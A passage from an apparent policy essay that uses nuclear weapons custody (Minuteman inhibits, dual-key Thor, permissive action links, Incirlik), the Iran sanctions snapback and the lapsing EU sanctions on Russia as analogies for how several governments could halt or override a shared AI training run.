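The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* explains that crews must answer a prompt every six hours. If nobody answers, the missiles do not launch, but they become ready to accept a launch command from an aircraft. Silence counts as a sign that the crews may be dead and lets somebody else act for them, whereas under an expiring permit it would count as a refusal. A training agreement that let a deputy sign for an absent government would have fewer false halts, but it would also give rivals a reason to make that government unreachable.

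Safeguards that rely on several voters are also weak until every voter is in place. The Fletcher committee warned that the period between activating the first missile and the first fifty would be extremely dangerous, because several of the squadron's safety rules would not yet be in effect. That period began during the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the commander of Strategic Air Command ordered the first ten missiles made ready before Boeing's technicians had finished testing them. The first went on alert on 27 October 1962. According to Hallsell, the airmen had to "kluge the system" to do it. A multinational project might likewise start training before every member's switch worked if it feared a rival. Its agreement could forbid the first run until each member had used its switch to stop the chips in a test.

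### A switch at every silo

The Fletcher committee also considered stationing one or more officers in a hardened room next to each silo. The officers would control a switch that cut power to the launch equipment, and the missile could not fire until they closed the switch. The Air Force's missile developers objected that staffing 600 silos around the clock would double the missiles' operating cost over five years. They also argued that people would relax other precautions if they knew somebody was guarding the switch. The committee dismissed this second objection as a matter of procedure and training.

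The committee then looked at moving the switches farther away. One officer near a launch center could control ten missiles, or a wing commander could control 150. This would be cheaper, but sabotage would become easier as the switches moved farther from the silos. The committee recommended a compromise, with remotely operated switches inside the launch centers.

Staffing costs would matter much less to a multinational AI project choosing between remote switches and trusted officials on site, because a few large data centers need far fewer officials than 600 silos.

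### Where the comparison with training fails

A missile launch is a single, irreversible act. An inhibit command can stop missiles that are still in their silos, but it cannot recall one that has left, so if the other launch centers override a crew's objection, the crew has no second chance. A training run needs permission for weeks or months, so a government that objects and loses one vote can return with better evidence before the next renewal.

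An override also has to work quickly in a missile squadron, because the force's main purpose is to launch when ordered and an incoming attack might destroy the silos within minutes. Training partners can usually accept a waiting period before an override takes effect.

The most important difference is that all the missile crews serve one government, while five countries sharing a training run have no common superior. A crew that inhibits an authorized launch is disobeying an order that the other crews can check, and overriding that crew restores the president's decision. The Air Force also screens its officers for reliability and can remove those it no longer trusts. If four countries override the fifth, they outvote another government, which may be the only one to have recognized a real danger. The missile squadrons are evidence that engineers can combine an easy halt with an override, but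 they do not establish that sovereign states should accept an override.

The silos are also all on American soil, so no other country can seize them, as a host country might have seized American nuclear weapons at allied bases.

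## American nuclear weapons on allied soil and the risk of seizure by the host

During the Cold War, the United States kept nuclear weapons in allied countries and planned for the allies' own forces to use some of them in a war. Defense Secretary McNamara put the number in NATO Europe at 7,000 in the late 1960s, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute that publishes declassified documents. American law did not allow the government to hand the weapons over in peacetime, but many of them were kept on the host's bases. No host is known to have seized a weapon, but American officials worried for decades that one might. Their papers show how they tried to maintain a veto over the use of weapons stored on another country's territory.

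### Two governments and two keys

At Bermuda in March 1957, President Dwight Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed in principle that Britain would receive American Thor nuclear missiles. The historians Twigg and Scott (2000) found that control over the missiles and warheads was a principal concern in the long negotiations that followed. In the end, British crews operated the missiles while the United States kept custody of the warheads. A British officer and an American officer each held a key, and a launch required both, so the arrangement became known as dual key.

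Dual key has two custodians, the American and host governments, and requires both to continue but only one to halt. Either government could therefore block a launch indefinitely, which a lone Minuteman crew cannot do.

The United States had also promised Britain a say over American bombers. *A matter of joint decision*, a history of the Murphy-Dean agreement that Macmillan and Eisenhower concluded in June 1958, explains how the two governments were to consult before using either American nuclear forces based in Britain or British forces with American warheads. On paper, Britain had much the same say over both. But a Thor could not fly until a British officer turned a key, whereas American crews needed no British key to take off with American bombs. Britain's veto over the bombers depended on the Americans keeping their word, or on British troops blocking the runway.

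Dual key also left unclear how much one side could do without the other. In September 1959 the MP William Warbey asked how far British commanders could go in bringing Thor missiles to fifteen minutes' readiness without instructions from both governments. According to Hansard (1959), the record of parliamentary debates, the defence minister replied that he had nothing to add to earlier explanations of what needed a joint decision. Warbey had reason to ask, because a partner that can take every step except the last on its own has little left to do if it decides to break the agreement.

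The American veto was weaker where allied air forces carried American bombs on their own aircraft. The host also supplied the pilots and usually the airfield. Squadrons with this role normally kept four aircraft on quick reaction alert, ready to take off at short notice, and the bombs might already be on board.

### What the congressional delegation found

The United States had once kept part of each weapon at home. In 1952 President Harry Truman was willing to store non-nuclear components in some allied countries, but he wanted to hold back the nuclear components and fly them out if needed. A host that seized such a store would not have had a working bomb. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, objected that fetching the missing parts during a war would take too long. In the following years the United States sent complete weapons to Europe.

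The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress, suspected that American custody had become a formality. In November and December 1960, a delegation led by Representative Chet Holifield visited fifteen nuclear weapon sites in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. Holifield described its findings to General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, at a closed meeting recorded in the committee's *Executive Session* (1962). The United States had technical custody, as the law required, but Holifield called it "just a token custody" because friendly nations held the weapons in practice.

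Holifield thought the United States could still argue that it possessed a warhead stored apart from its missile. He found the argument harder to make for bombs aboard allied aircraft on the runway, because the Defense Department had delegated their security to the host as well. To reach NATO's supreme commander, General Lauris Norstad, in Paris, one base relied on commercial and local telephone lines that the host could have cut in a dispute.

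Turkey worried the committee most. The Turkish army had overthrown the government in May 1960, and committee staff told the State Department that coup leaders might seize a poorly protected weapon and use it to threaten their rivals. The staff had also heard that Norstad twice nearly ordered every weapon out of the country. According to the National Security Archive, Norstad denied this, saying that officers had only checked that the routine evacuation plans were up to date and that he had not known about the check at the time. His denial casts doubt on the story, but the delegation based its findings about custody on what its members had seen at the bases.

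A typical clause in the agreements with host countries, quoted in a State Department memo of February 1961, made custody an American responsibility and promised personnel to carry it out, but did not explain how they would keep control. The department had negotiated such agreements without asking for the details. When it tried to send someone to inspect the sites in the summer of 1960, Norstad objected, and the Pentagon did not supply the technical agreements until 30 January 1961. The memo concluded that once the military had joined warheads to their delivery systems, nobody could judge the controls properly without seeing them in place. It also predicted that constant military pressure to make the weapons quicker to use would erode the rules. Senator Wallace Bennett, who had served on the delegation's subcommittee, feared that local pressures would weaken custody until it was little more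 than a piece of paper.

Weapons were also hard to withdraw once deployed. In 1959 Henry Owen, a State Department planner, warned that the United States could not easily recall Jupiter missiles from Turkey if an irresponsible government came to power there. The Kennedy administration later considered cancelling the deployment but went ahead, partly because Turkey opposed cancellation.

### How the findings led to coded locks

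Harold Agnew, a physicist and consultant to the committee, suggested fitting the weapons with an electronic device under American master control. Holifield recalled that it was meant to protect against seizure or a "Colonel's Revolt". The devices became known as permissive action links. They keep a weapon from working until somebody enters a code, so a person can hold the weapon without being able to use it.

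Kennedy was reading the delegation's report in February 1961, a month after taking office. According to the *Debrief of President's Meeting with JCS on 23 Feb 1961* (1961), he asked the Joint Chiefs whether American control of the weapons "actually conformed to law". The National Security Archive reports that Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to NATO allies until plans for the locks were under way. Kennedy had decided to resume sending them by 1 May 1962, the date of the *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962).

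The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), a directive Kennedy issued on 6 June 1962, ordered locks for all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use them. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had given him five options. The narrowest covered only Jupiter missiles and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert, and would have cost about $3 million. Kennedy chose the broadest, at about $23 million, which Wiesner expected to take until August 1964.

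Wiesner listed four things that a lock might achieve, in increasing order of difficulty:

1. Stop a mentally ill individual from using a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements for American control.
3. Prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces during a crisis or battle.
4. Make a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that had seized it.

Wiesner thought the available locks would probably stop an individual and would deter unauthorized use by forces holding the weapons. He trusted them least to stop an ally from seizing a weapon, which was one reason officials wanted them. He wrote that this fourth aim "cannot be fully achieved" until engineers developed weapons that would destroy themselves if somebody tried to bypass the lock.

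The protection also depended on where the code was kept. Wiesner noted that any level of command could hold it, including the American custodial officer at the site. If that officer held it, the weapon would be as ready for use as before, but a host that captured the base might capture the code too. A code kept at a distant headquarters would be safer from the host but more likely to be unavailable when American forces needed it.

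Lemnitzer worried about that second possibility. If an attack destroyed a headquarters or cut communications, American troops could have weapons they could not use. A broken link would cause a false halt, as it would with an expiring permit. Holifield shared some of this concern. He wanted locks on weapons that foreign forces could reach, but saw no need for them on American ships.

A coded lock gives a veto only to whoever holds the code. A host that wants its own veto still needs a key, a promise from the code holder, or control of the base. Italy, for instance, wanted control over the use of any nuclear weapon on its territory. Under dual key, each government had to take part in a launch, so either could block it.

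### Rules, locks and guards

A host that breaks an agreement faces different obstacles depending on how its partner has protected the weapon.

| Protection | What troops at the gate could do | What the host could do with more time |
|---|---|---|
| A rule requiring both governments' consent | Ignore it | Ignore it |
| A lock whose code is kept abroad | Take the weapon but not the code | Possibly bypass the lock |
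| Guards able to disable the weapon | Overpower them before they act | Try to repair or rebuild whatever they disabled |

The consent rule matters only while the host cares about the consequences of breaking it. Those consequences could be serious, since most hosts relied on the United States for their defence, but they would come after the seizure. A second key kept on the same base adds little protection, because the host's soldiers could take it from the officer holding it.

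A code held away from the base is harder to take by force, because the host's troops can capture everyone there and still not learn it. But the troops control the site, so they can let specialists work on the weapon for as long as nobody drives them out. Wiesner's interest in making weapons self-destruct reflected this weakness.

Guards who can disable a weapon only need to do so before they lose the base. The delegation's report recommended that American teams have their own vehicles for evacuating warheads and their own means of destroying them. Deciding when to act is difficult, because a team that waits for certainty may be too late, but destroying the weapons over a misunderstanding would damage an alliance and leave the United States without those weapons. A host can make the decision harder by moving in gradually or by cutting the telephone line to the officer who has to make it.

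An American veto on paper therefore protected a weapon from its host only if the host still needed something kept elsewhere, or if Americans could destroy the weapon in time. What the host needed was the nuclear component in the early 1950s and the code after 1962. No host tried to take a weapon, so there is no direct evidence of how well either safeguard would have worked.

### Greece and Turkey after the invasion of Cyprus

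In July 1974 the military junta that ruled Greece toppled the government of Cyprus, and Turkey invaded the island. Turkish forces eventually occupied nearly 40% of it, and the junta collapsed, according to the Department of Defense's official history. Greece and Turkey were both NATO members with American nuclear weapons on their soil. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told the British foreign secretary, James Callaghan, by telephone that the weapons in the two countries "had been secured". The phrase could mean anything from posting more guards to moving the weapons, so it suggests that American officials were concerned but doesn't show how the weapons were protected.

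Congress cut off military aid to Turkey in February 1975, and Turkey responded by closing American installations, except for two air bases with NATO missions. One was Incirlik, in southern Turkey, where the United States stored nuclear weapons. On 9 August 1975 President Gerald Ford discussed the weapons' security with Defense Secretary James Schlesinger and General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The National Security Archive, which published the record of the discussion, thinks the three men may have feared that Turkish forces would seize the storage area.

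Brown reported that during the takeover of the American facilities "a couple of Turks wandered into these areas". Under the existing instructions, an American officer who could not communicate with the outside had discretion to start shooting, and Turkey could have cut communications at any moment. Brown wanted the officer to hold fire unless the intrusion was an obvious raid. This would have made Americans less likely to kill two lost soldiers, but it would also have given a disguised raid more time.

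To avoid a "nasty incident," Schlesinger planned to tell the Turkish government that there had been some mistake and then take the weapons out. That would have removed the danger of seizure, but only if Turkey let the weapons leave. Turkey did not try to seize them, and Brown thought the Turks had behaved very responsibly. Congress kept the embargo until 1978, when Turkey restored American access to its military facilities. Turkish restraint, more than locks or guards, seems to explain why the crisis passed quietly.

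### Incirlik after the attempted coup

On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdogan. Incirlik Air Base then held about 50 American nuclear bombs, according to unofficial estimates. *Interviews Reveal Chaos at Incirlik on Night of Coup Attempt in Turkey* (2016), based on accounts people at the base gave The Washington Post, reports that a Turkish aircraft left the base to refuel the rebel jets that would bomb parliament. The control tower lost power while American aircraft were on missions over Syria and Iraq. The base's Turkish commander walked across the tarmac to ask the Americans for asylum. They refused, and Turkish authorities later arrested him.

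The government arrested other Turkish personnel at the base, eleven in all by the Sunday after the coup, according to Fortune (2016). It also cut off outside electricity to the base for about a week. The Los Angeles Times' *How a stockpile of America's nuclear weapons got tangled up* (2016) reported that the 3,000 American personnel had orders to stay inside the gates. In Business Insider's *50 H-bombs are 'waiting to be used or misused'*, a Pentagon spokesman said backup generators were coping, but a long outage might force adjustments.

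Both the rebels and the elected government posed a danger at Incirlik. The base commander was accused of joining the rebels, which made the "Colonel's Revolt" of 1960 look less far-fetched. The government controlled the power supply and the airspace, so it could pressure the Americans without approaching the weapons. A host could stop the part of a training run on its territory in the same way, whatever the agreed halt threshold.

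The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Turkey*, which Woolf wrote for members of Congress that August, describes how American forces guarded the bombs in underground vaults inside aircraft shelters. The bombs reportedly had coded locks. These measures were designed to delay intruders until security forces could defeat them. A determined group with inside help might get into the vaults and eventually disable the locks, but American and NATO forces would meanwhile be using every means to recover the weapon. Woolf judged the group's chance of success extremely low.

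That judgment is more convincing for rebels than for a host government. Rebels at Incirlik would have had to work quickly, and the Turkish government would probably have helped to stop them. If the government itself had decided to keep the bombs, American reinforcements would have had to fight their way into an ally's territory, and the vaults would have been of little use if Turkish forces could open them before the reinforcements arrived.

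Turkey also lacked aircraft equipped to deliver the bombs, so the code alone would not have been enough to use them. But Turkey did not let the United States station such aircraft at Incirlik either, which made the bombs harder to remove. In a crisis, the United States or another ally would have to fly in to collect them, and Turkey had temporarily closed the airspace above the base after the coup.

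The coup revived a debate about moving the bombs to other NATO bases with suitable vaults. Woolf noted that moving them might make Turkey doubt the American commitment to its defence, and that the new host would have to approve. In October 2019, during a dispute between the United States and Turkey over Syria, the National Security Archive reported that 50 American nuclear weapons were still at Incirlik.

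## One state's power to restore United Nations sanctions on Iran

Under dual key, either of two governments could block a missile launch. Similarly, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran let any one of several governments start a process that would bring back United Nations sanctions, and the others could not easily prevent it.

From 2006, the UN Security Council, whose sanctions bind every member state, adopted a series of resolutions against Iran's nuclear programme. Under the nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran agreed to limit the programme and allow inspections in exchange for relief from the Council's sanctions. The other participants were China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union. On 20 July 2015 the Council unanimously endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, which also contains the "snapback" procedure for restoring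 the sanctions.

If sanctions relief is compared to a training run, restoring the sanctions is the halt.

### How the snapback reversed the veto

The resolution, printed in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), sets out these steps:

1. A participant state notifies the Council of something it believes to be significant non-performance of the deal by another participant.
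2. The Council votes within 30 days on a draft resolution to continue the relief. If no member has submitted a draft within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the Council does not adopt the draft, the old sanctions apply again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

The state that gave notice can stop the process by telling the Council that the issue has been resolved.

A Council resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it by voting against it. A veto normally stops the Council from imposing sanctions. The snapback instead made the Council vote on continuing sanctions relief, so that a veto would bring the sanctions back. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran*, the purpose was to prevent any permanent member from blocking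 their return.

| Proposal before the Council | Effect of one permanent member's vote against |
|---|---|
| Impose new sanctions | No sanctions |
| Continue relief after a notification | Sanctions return |
| Lift the restored sanctions | Sanctions stay |

If the five permanent members are the custodians, any one of them can end relief by notifying the Council and vetoing the draft, so h = 1. Relief continues only if the draft gets at least nine votes and none of the five votes against it, so in effect m = 5. Since h + m is greater than n, the halt lasts, because the other four cannot lift the sanctions again without the fifth.

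Germany and Iran could also notify the Council, but neither has a permanent seat. If Germany had acted alone, it would have needed a permanent member to veto the draft, or at least seven of the fifteen members to decline to support it.

A permanent member that abstains does not block the draft, whereas an absent custodian blocks a five-of-five permit. The countdown starts only when somebody complains, so sanctions relief did not depend on routine renewals. European Union sanctions, by contrast, lapse unless all members renew them. Ending relief takes thirty days, which leaves time to negotiate over sanctions but would be a long time to keep training a model that one government considers dangerous.

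### The American attempt in 2020

The United States stopped carrying out the deal on 8 May 2018 and began reimposing its own sanctions on Iran. On 20 August 2020 it notified the Council of Iranian non-performance and claimed to have triggered the snapback. The validity of that claim depended on whether the United States was still a participant after leaving the deal.

In *Letter dated 21 August 2020*, Craft (2020), the American ambassador to the UN, relied on the wording of the resolution. Paragraph 10 names the United States among the "JCPOA participants", and paragraph 11 gives any "JCPOA participant State" the power to notify. The word "State" excludes the European Union, so Craft argued that the drafters had considered who should hold the power and could have limited it to countries still carrying out the deal. Craft also argued that the deal was a non-binding political arrangement, separate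 from the resolution, so leaving the deal could not change rights that the Council had granted, and only the Council could amend its own text.

Critics argued that the United States had given up this right by withdrawing from the deal. Some added that a state cannot use a legal right while violating the obligations that come with it. Craft replied that the United States had violated none, because the deal imposed no legal obligations.

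The text is unclear on this point. The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that the deal has no withdrawal clause and that no Council resolution had changed the United States' status. It also said that "participants" might only identify the countries involved in July 2015, and might not be intended to cover a government that later stopped carrying out its commitments.

Thirteen of the fifteen Council members, all except the United States and the Dominican Republic, wrote to deny that the United States could use the snapback, according to *Status Update since our August Forecast* (2020) by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. Indonesia, then the Council's president, said it could take no further action without a consensus. The Jakarta Post's *New UN council president stands by dismissal of US sanctions move* (2020) reported that Niger,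 the next president, took the same position. On Craft's reading, the sanctions would return after thirty days even if nobody submitted a draft resolution, but in practice sanctions relief continued.

The snapback's strength helps explain why the argument was about whether the United States was still a participant. If the thirteen had accepted that it was, it could have vetoed any draft they supported, so their only way to save the sanctions relief was to deny that its notification counted. The United States also had little to lose from ending the relief, since it had already withdrawn its own. It was in a similar position to a state that has escaped the lock on its own chips and can stop everyone else's.

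A training agreement would need a rule on whether a country that leaves can still sign. If one of five countries left but its public key stayed on the chips' list of authorised signers, the chips would continue to accept its signature, much as Craft argued that the United States kept its power under the resolution after leaving the nuclear deal. If changing the list takes all five signatures, the departing country would have to approve its own removal. The partners could avoid this by agreeing in advance that a country loses its key when it gives formal notice of withdrawal. Removing a country for breaking the rules is harder, because the others could accuse it of a violation just as it was about to stop the run.

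### The European notification in 2025

Under Resolution 2231, the snapback was set to expire on 18 October 2025. If no government had used it by then, the old sanctions would have ended permanently and the Council would have stopped considering Iran's nuclear programme. The process takes thirty days, so a government that wanted to use it had to give notice by about mid-September.

Britain, France and Germany, known as the E3, gave notice on 28 August. The E3 (2025) said that each was acting individually, so notice from any one of them would have been enough. They cited Iran's growing stockpile of highly enriched uranium, for which they saw no credible civilian use.

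South Korea, then president of the Council, submitted the required draft on 8 September, and the Council voted on 19 September. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to continue relief, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. Russia and China then proposed extending the resolution by six months, to 18 April 2026. The Council rejected that proposal on 26 September, with every member voting as before, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned at 8 p.m. New York time the next day.

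The trigger worked as designed despite objections from two permanent members, Russia and China. The draft to continue sanctions relief fell five votes short, so the relief would have ended even without a veto. The snapback still made the difference because it left Russia and China with nothing to veto. Under the ordinary procedure, nine votes would have been just enough to adopt new sanctions, but either country could have vetoed them.

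In 2020 thirteen Council members opposed the notification, and sanctions relief continued. In 2025 nine voted against relief, and it ended. Both outcomes matched the majority's view, so neither episode tested whether a single permanent member could prevail against most of the Council, as the rule was supposed to allow.

The resolution's end date may also have made the E3 more likely to restore the sanctions. Britain said it had offered to extend the resolution if Iran cooperated with inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium and returned to serious negotiations. Without an extension, the E3 would have lost their power to restore the sanctions if they had waited for more talks. Custodians whose right to stop a training run was about to expire would have the same reason to use it.

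### The legal dispute over the 2025 notification

Russia had objected before the E3 acted. In *Letter dated 11 August 2025*, Polyanskiy (2025) argued that the resolution made the deal legally binding, because the Council had endorsed the deal, attached it to the resolution and cited the article of the UN Charter that obliges members to carry out Council decisions. This contradicts Craft's view that the two documents were separate. If Polyanskiy is right, a state's rights under the resolution can depend on how it has behaved under the deal.

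Polyanskiy accused the E3 of breaking the deal themselves by keeping sanctions that they were due to lift on 18 October 2023. He argued that international law prevents a party from claiming rights under an agreement while failing to meet its obligations, and that Iran's own departures from the deal were a lawful response to the American withdrawal. The E3 answered that they had kept the sanctions because Iran had been abandoning its commitments since 2019.

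The other main objection was that the E3 had not followed the deal's dispute process, which begins in a joint commission of the participants and can go on to their foreign ministers and an advisory board. Polyanskiy argued that a state must complete these stages before it notifies the Council. The E3 said they had started the process in January 2020, but he replied that the commission had never agreed to activate it. The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) likewise called the notification a breach of that process.

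Britain answered that the resolution requires only a notification by a participant that believes another has failed to meet its commitments. The text supports this reading. Paragraph 11 refers to what the notifying state "believes", and paragraph 10 only "encourages" participants to use the deal's own procedures. The Russian reading would also have greatly weakened the trigger. Polyanskiy held that participants first had to fix gaps in the dispute process by consensus, so Iran, as a participant, could have kept a complaint against itself from reaching the Council.

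Resolution 2231 names no court to decide between these arguments. A training agreement could reduce the problem by setting a fixed deadline for each stage of a dispute, after which the complaint would advance without anyone's consent.

### A halt that some states did not recognise

After the second September vote, Russia's representative told the Council that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback" (RFE/RL, 2025). Iran's ambassador had said after the first vote that his country recognised no obligation to implement the outcome. Russia, Iran and China hold that Resolution 2231 expired completely on 18 October 2025. Under the resolution, restored sanctions remain in force after that date, so this argument also depends on whether the snapback was valid.

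The UN Secretariat treated the restoration of sanctions as valid. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*, an account of a June 2026 Council meeting, the Secretariat put the old sanctions list back online, along with the website of the Council committee that oversees the sanctions. The sanctions include a freeze on Iranian assets abroad and a ban on arms deals.

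The committee barely functions. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026) found that it held no meetings between late September 2025 and 10 March 2026. But it considered nine requests for exemptions from the asset freeze and objected to none, which suggests that some governments were applying the freeze. For each request, China and Russia wrote that they did not consider themselves bound.

The committee works by consensus, so the two countries could block most of what it tried to do. In April they opposed an American request to update the sanctions list and rejected the candidates for a panel of experts that would report violations, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). They could not stop the Council from discussing the sanctions, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. They opposed holding meetings in March and June, and each time the Council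 voted 11 to 2 to go ahead.

The panel of UN experts meant to check compliance with the sanctions never started work, and its mandate was due to expire on 26 September 2026. On 17 September, eleven members voted for a US proposal to extend it by one year, but Russia and China vetoed it, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026). The sanctions and the committee had no end date, but the panel did. Continuing the monitoring therefore needed a new resolution, and the ordinary veto applied again, even though one state had been able to start the process of restoring the sanctions.

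Jennifer Locetta, an American deputy ambassador, said the vetoes were meant to hide Russian and Chinese cooperation with Iran. Russia replied that the snapback was illegal, so a panel resting on it had no legal basis.

In September 2025 the analyst Behnam Ben Taleblu told RFE/RL that he would judge the snapback by whether the United States and Europe could recreate the panel. By that standard it has failed so far. Its effect on Iran is harder to judge because the United States also enforces its own sanctions and went to war with Iran alongside Israel in February 2026. UN inspectors have been unable to verify the state of Iran's enriched uranium since American and Israeli strikes in June 2025, so nobody outside Iran can say with confidence whether the restored sanctions have slowed its nuclear work.

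*UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026) reported on 1 October that Britain had told the General Assembly the sanctions still bound every member state. The same day, Massoud (2026) reported in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* that the United States wanted a new body to monitor them. One possible model is the team that countries including the United States, Britain, France and Germany set up after a Russian veto in 2024 ended UN monitoring of sanctions on North Korea. Such a team would not need Russian or Chinese approval, but it would lack a Security Council mandate.

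If a halt to AI training were only a legal order, it could fail in the same way. Suppose one of five countries validly stops a run, and two of the others declare the halt void and keep their data centers working. The three that obey would lose running time while the other two moved ahead. Expiring permits would stop the chips in all five countries, even those that rejected the halt, unless someone bypassed the locks on the chips. The partners would still need inspectors to check for tampering. They could appoint the inspectors before the first run, with a mandate that lasts as long as the agreement, so that a country that rejects a halt cannot also veto the inspections.

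## European Union sanctions that lapse unless all members renew them

The European Union's sanctions on Russia expire on a fixed date unless all 27 members agree to renew them, so one state's objection can end them. This differs from the UN's sanctions on Iran, which one state's objection could bring back. The EU sanctions are like AI training under an expiring permit, because both need renewed permission to continue. There are n = 27 members, of which m = 27 must agree to continue the sanctions and h = 1 can halt them.

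The EU first imposed economic sanctions on Russia in July 2014 and greatly expanded them after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, according to *Russia’s war of aggression against Ukraine* (2026), a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The sanctions restrict trade, finance, energy and technology. For about a decade, the members renewed them six months at a time. Travel bans and asset freezes on named people and companies also expire every six months, but on different dates, so a government that wanted to bargain had four renewal deadlines a year.

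In 2022 the EU froze about €210 billion belonging to Russia's central bank, the most valuable asset under the sanctions. If the sanctions lapsed, Russia could reclaim the money.

Members can abstain on foreign policy decisions, including sanctions renewals, without blocking them, but they may then lose the right to vote on a later decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-457/24* (2026) describes how Hungary abstained in May 2024 on allocating profits from the frozen assets to support for Ukraine. A month later, the committee spending the first instalment ruled that Hungary could not vote on it because it had abstained in May.

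The economic sanctions came up for renewal about twenty times between 2015 and 2025 and never lapsed. If each government had independently had a 1% chance of refusing each time, about 24% of renewals would have failed, and the chance of twenty successes in a row would have been less than 1 in 200. Actual refusals must be rarer than that, probably because a government that threatens to refuse can usually get a concession in return for agreeing.

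### What Hungary obtained in 2025

The economic sanctions were due to expire on 31 January 2025. The EU had planned to renew them at the end of 2024, but Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, blocked the decision for several weeks, according to MIA's *Hungary lifts veto on renewal of EU sanctions on Russia*. His government first argued that the EU should wait until Donald Trump became US president. That argument weakened when Trump threatened Russia with tougher sanctions. Orbán, who said he had "pulled the handbrake" (Telex, *Szijjártó approves extension of sanctions, says Hungary received requested guarantees*, 2025), then demanded that Ukraine reopen the pipeline that had carried Russian gas to central Europe.

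Liboreiro (2025) pointed out in *Hungary backs down from veto threat and allows renewal of EU sanctions* that Hungary had used its veto to bargain before, but had never threatened the whole set of sanctions. EU ambassadors failed to settle the dispute on Friday 24 January. Foreign ministers renewed the sanctions the following Monday, four days before they would have expired.

Hungary got much less than it had asked for. Ukraine refused to restart the flow of Russian gas. In a non-binding statement, the European Commission, the EU's executive, called energy infrastructure a matter of EU security and offered to include Hungary in talks with Ukraine about gas supplies. Hungary's foreign minister said his country had received the guarantees it wanted. Gavin, Vinocur and colleagues (2025) called the statement "noncommittal" in *Hungary backs down in EU Russia sanctions standoff*.

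The next renewal, in March, came closer to failing. It covered more than 2,400 named people and businesses, and Hungary vetoed it three times in one week, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *EU renews sanctions on Russia after being held to ransom* (2025). Hungary wanted several Russians taken off the list, including the sports minister, a banker and the sister of the mining tycoon Alisher Usmanov. The other members eventually approved removals, and all 27 renewed the sanctions on 14 March, the day before they would have expired.

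The economic sanctions came up for renewal again in summer 2025. B360's *EU leaders agree to prolong Russia sanctions* (2025) reported that officials were drawing up contingency plans in case Orbán refused. He did not, and on 26 June EU leaders agreed to extend the sanctions, five weeks before they were due to lapse.

In all three cases the sanctions continued without interruption. Reaching unanimity in 2025 took a vague statement, the removal of a few names from the sanctions list and a good deal of officials' time.

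### How the majority escaped the veto

In October 2025 EU leaders discussed a €140 billion loan to Ukraine backed by the frozen Russian assets. The loan would have made a Hungarian refusal to renew the sanctions more dangerous, because Russia could have reclaimed the assets while the loan was still outstanding. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explained that concern about such a veto led the EU to look for another way to keep the assets frozen.

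On 12 December 2025 the Council, where member governments vote, prohibited any transfer of the Russian central bank's assets or reserves. It based the ban on Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows emergency measures against serious economic difficulties. Such measures need only a qualified majority, meaning at least 15 of the 27 members, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Twenty-five members voted in favour and two against, according to LaPresse's *Ukraine EU countries give green light to indefinite freeze on Russian assets* (2025), with Hungary and Slovakia opposed.

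The new freeze also has no expiry date. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025), it is to end once three conditions hold:

1. Russia has stopped its war against Ukraine.
2. Russia has provided enough reparations for Ukraine to rebuild without economic or financial harm to the EU.
3. Russia's actions no longer pose a serious risk to the EU's economy.

The Council would then amend the regulation on a proposal from the Commission. The Commission must review the freeze by 31 December 2026 and every year after, but the freeze does not lapse if a review is late. The Moscow Times' *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU’s Indefinite Asset Freeze in European Court* (2026) reported that a majority would renew the freeze every six months, but the regulation requires no such vote.

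| | Freeze under the sanctions | Freeze under Article 122 |
|---|---|---|
| Consent needed to continue | All 27 members at each renewal | None after the first vote |
| Result if nobody acts | The freeze lapses | The freeze continues |
| Who could end it | Any one member, by refusing to renew | A qualified majority, on a proposal from the Commission |

The majority replaced an asset freeze that lapsed unless every member renewed it with one that lasts until members vote to end it. For a training run, this would be like replacing an expiring permit with a stop command. One member could previously end the freeze by refusing to renew it, but ending it now takes at least fifteen. Four members can keep the assets frozen against the wishes of the other 23 if the four have more than 35% of the EU's population.

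To use Article 122, the Council had to present the freeze as economic policy. It argued that Russia would spend any returned money on the war and on sabotage inside the EU, both of which would damage the European economy. As evidence of earlier damage, it cited the more than €365 billion that members spent between 2022 and 2024 to protect households and businesses from high energy prices.

Orbán called the move unlawful and said it would do "irreparable damage to the Union", according to Reuters' *Hungary protests EU plan to freeze Russian assets using majority vote*. Belga News Agency's *EU member states agree to indefinite immobilisation of frozen Russian assets* quoted another objection, that the emergency was in Ukraine, which is not in the EU. *From Security to Economics* (2025), a legal commentary on Verfassungsblog, argued that the freeze was still mainly foreign policy, so the Council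 had exceeded the powers members had given the EU under Article 122.

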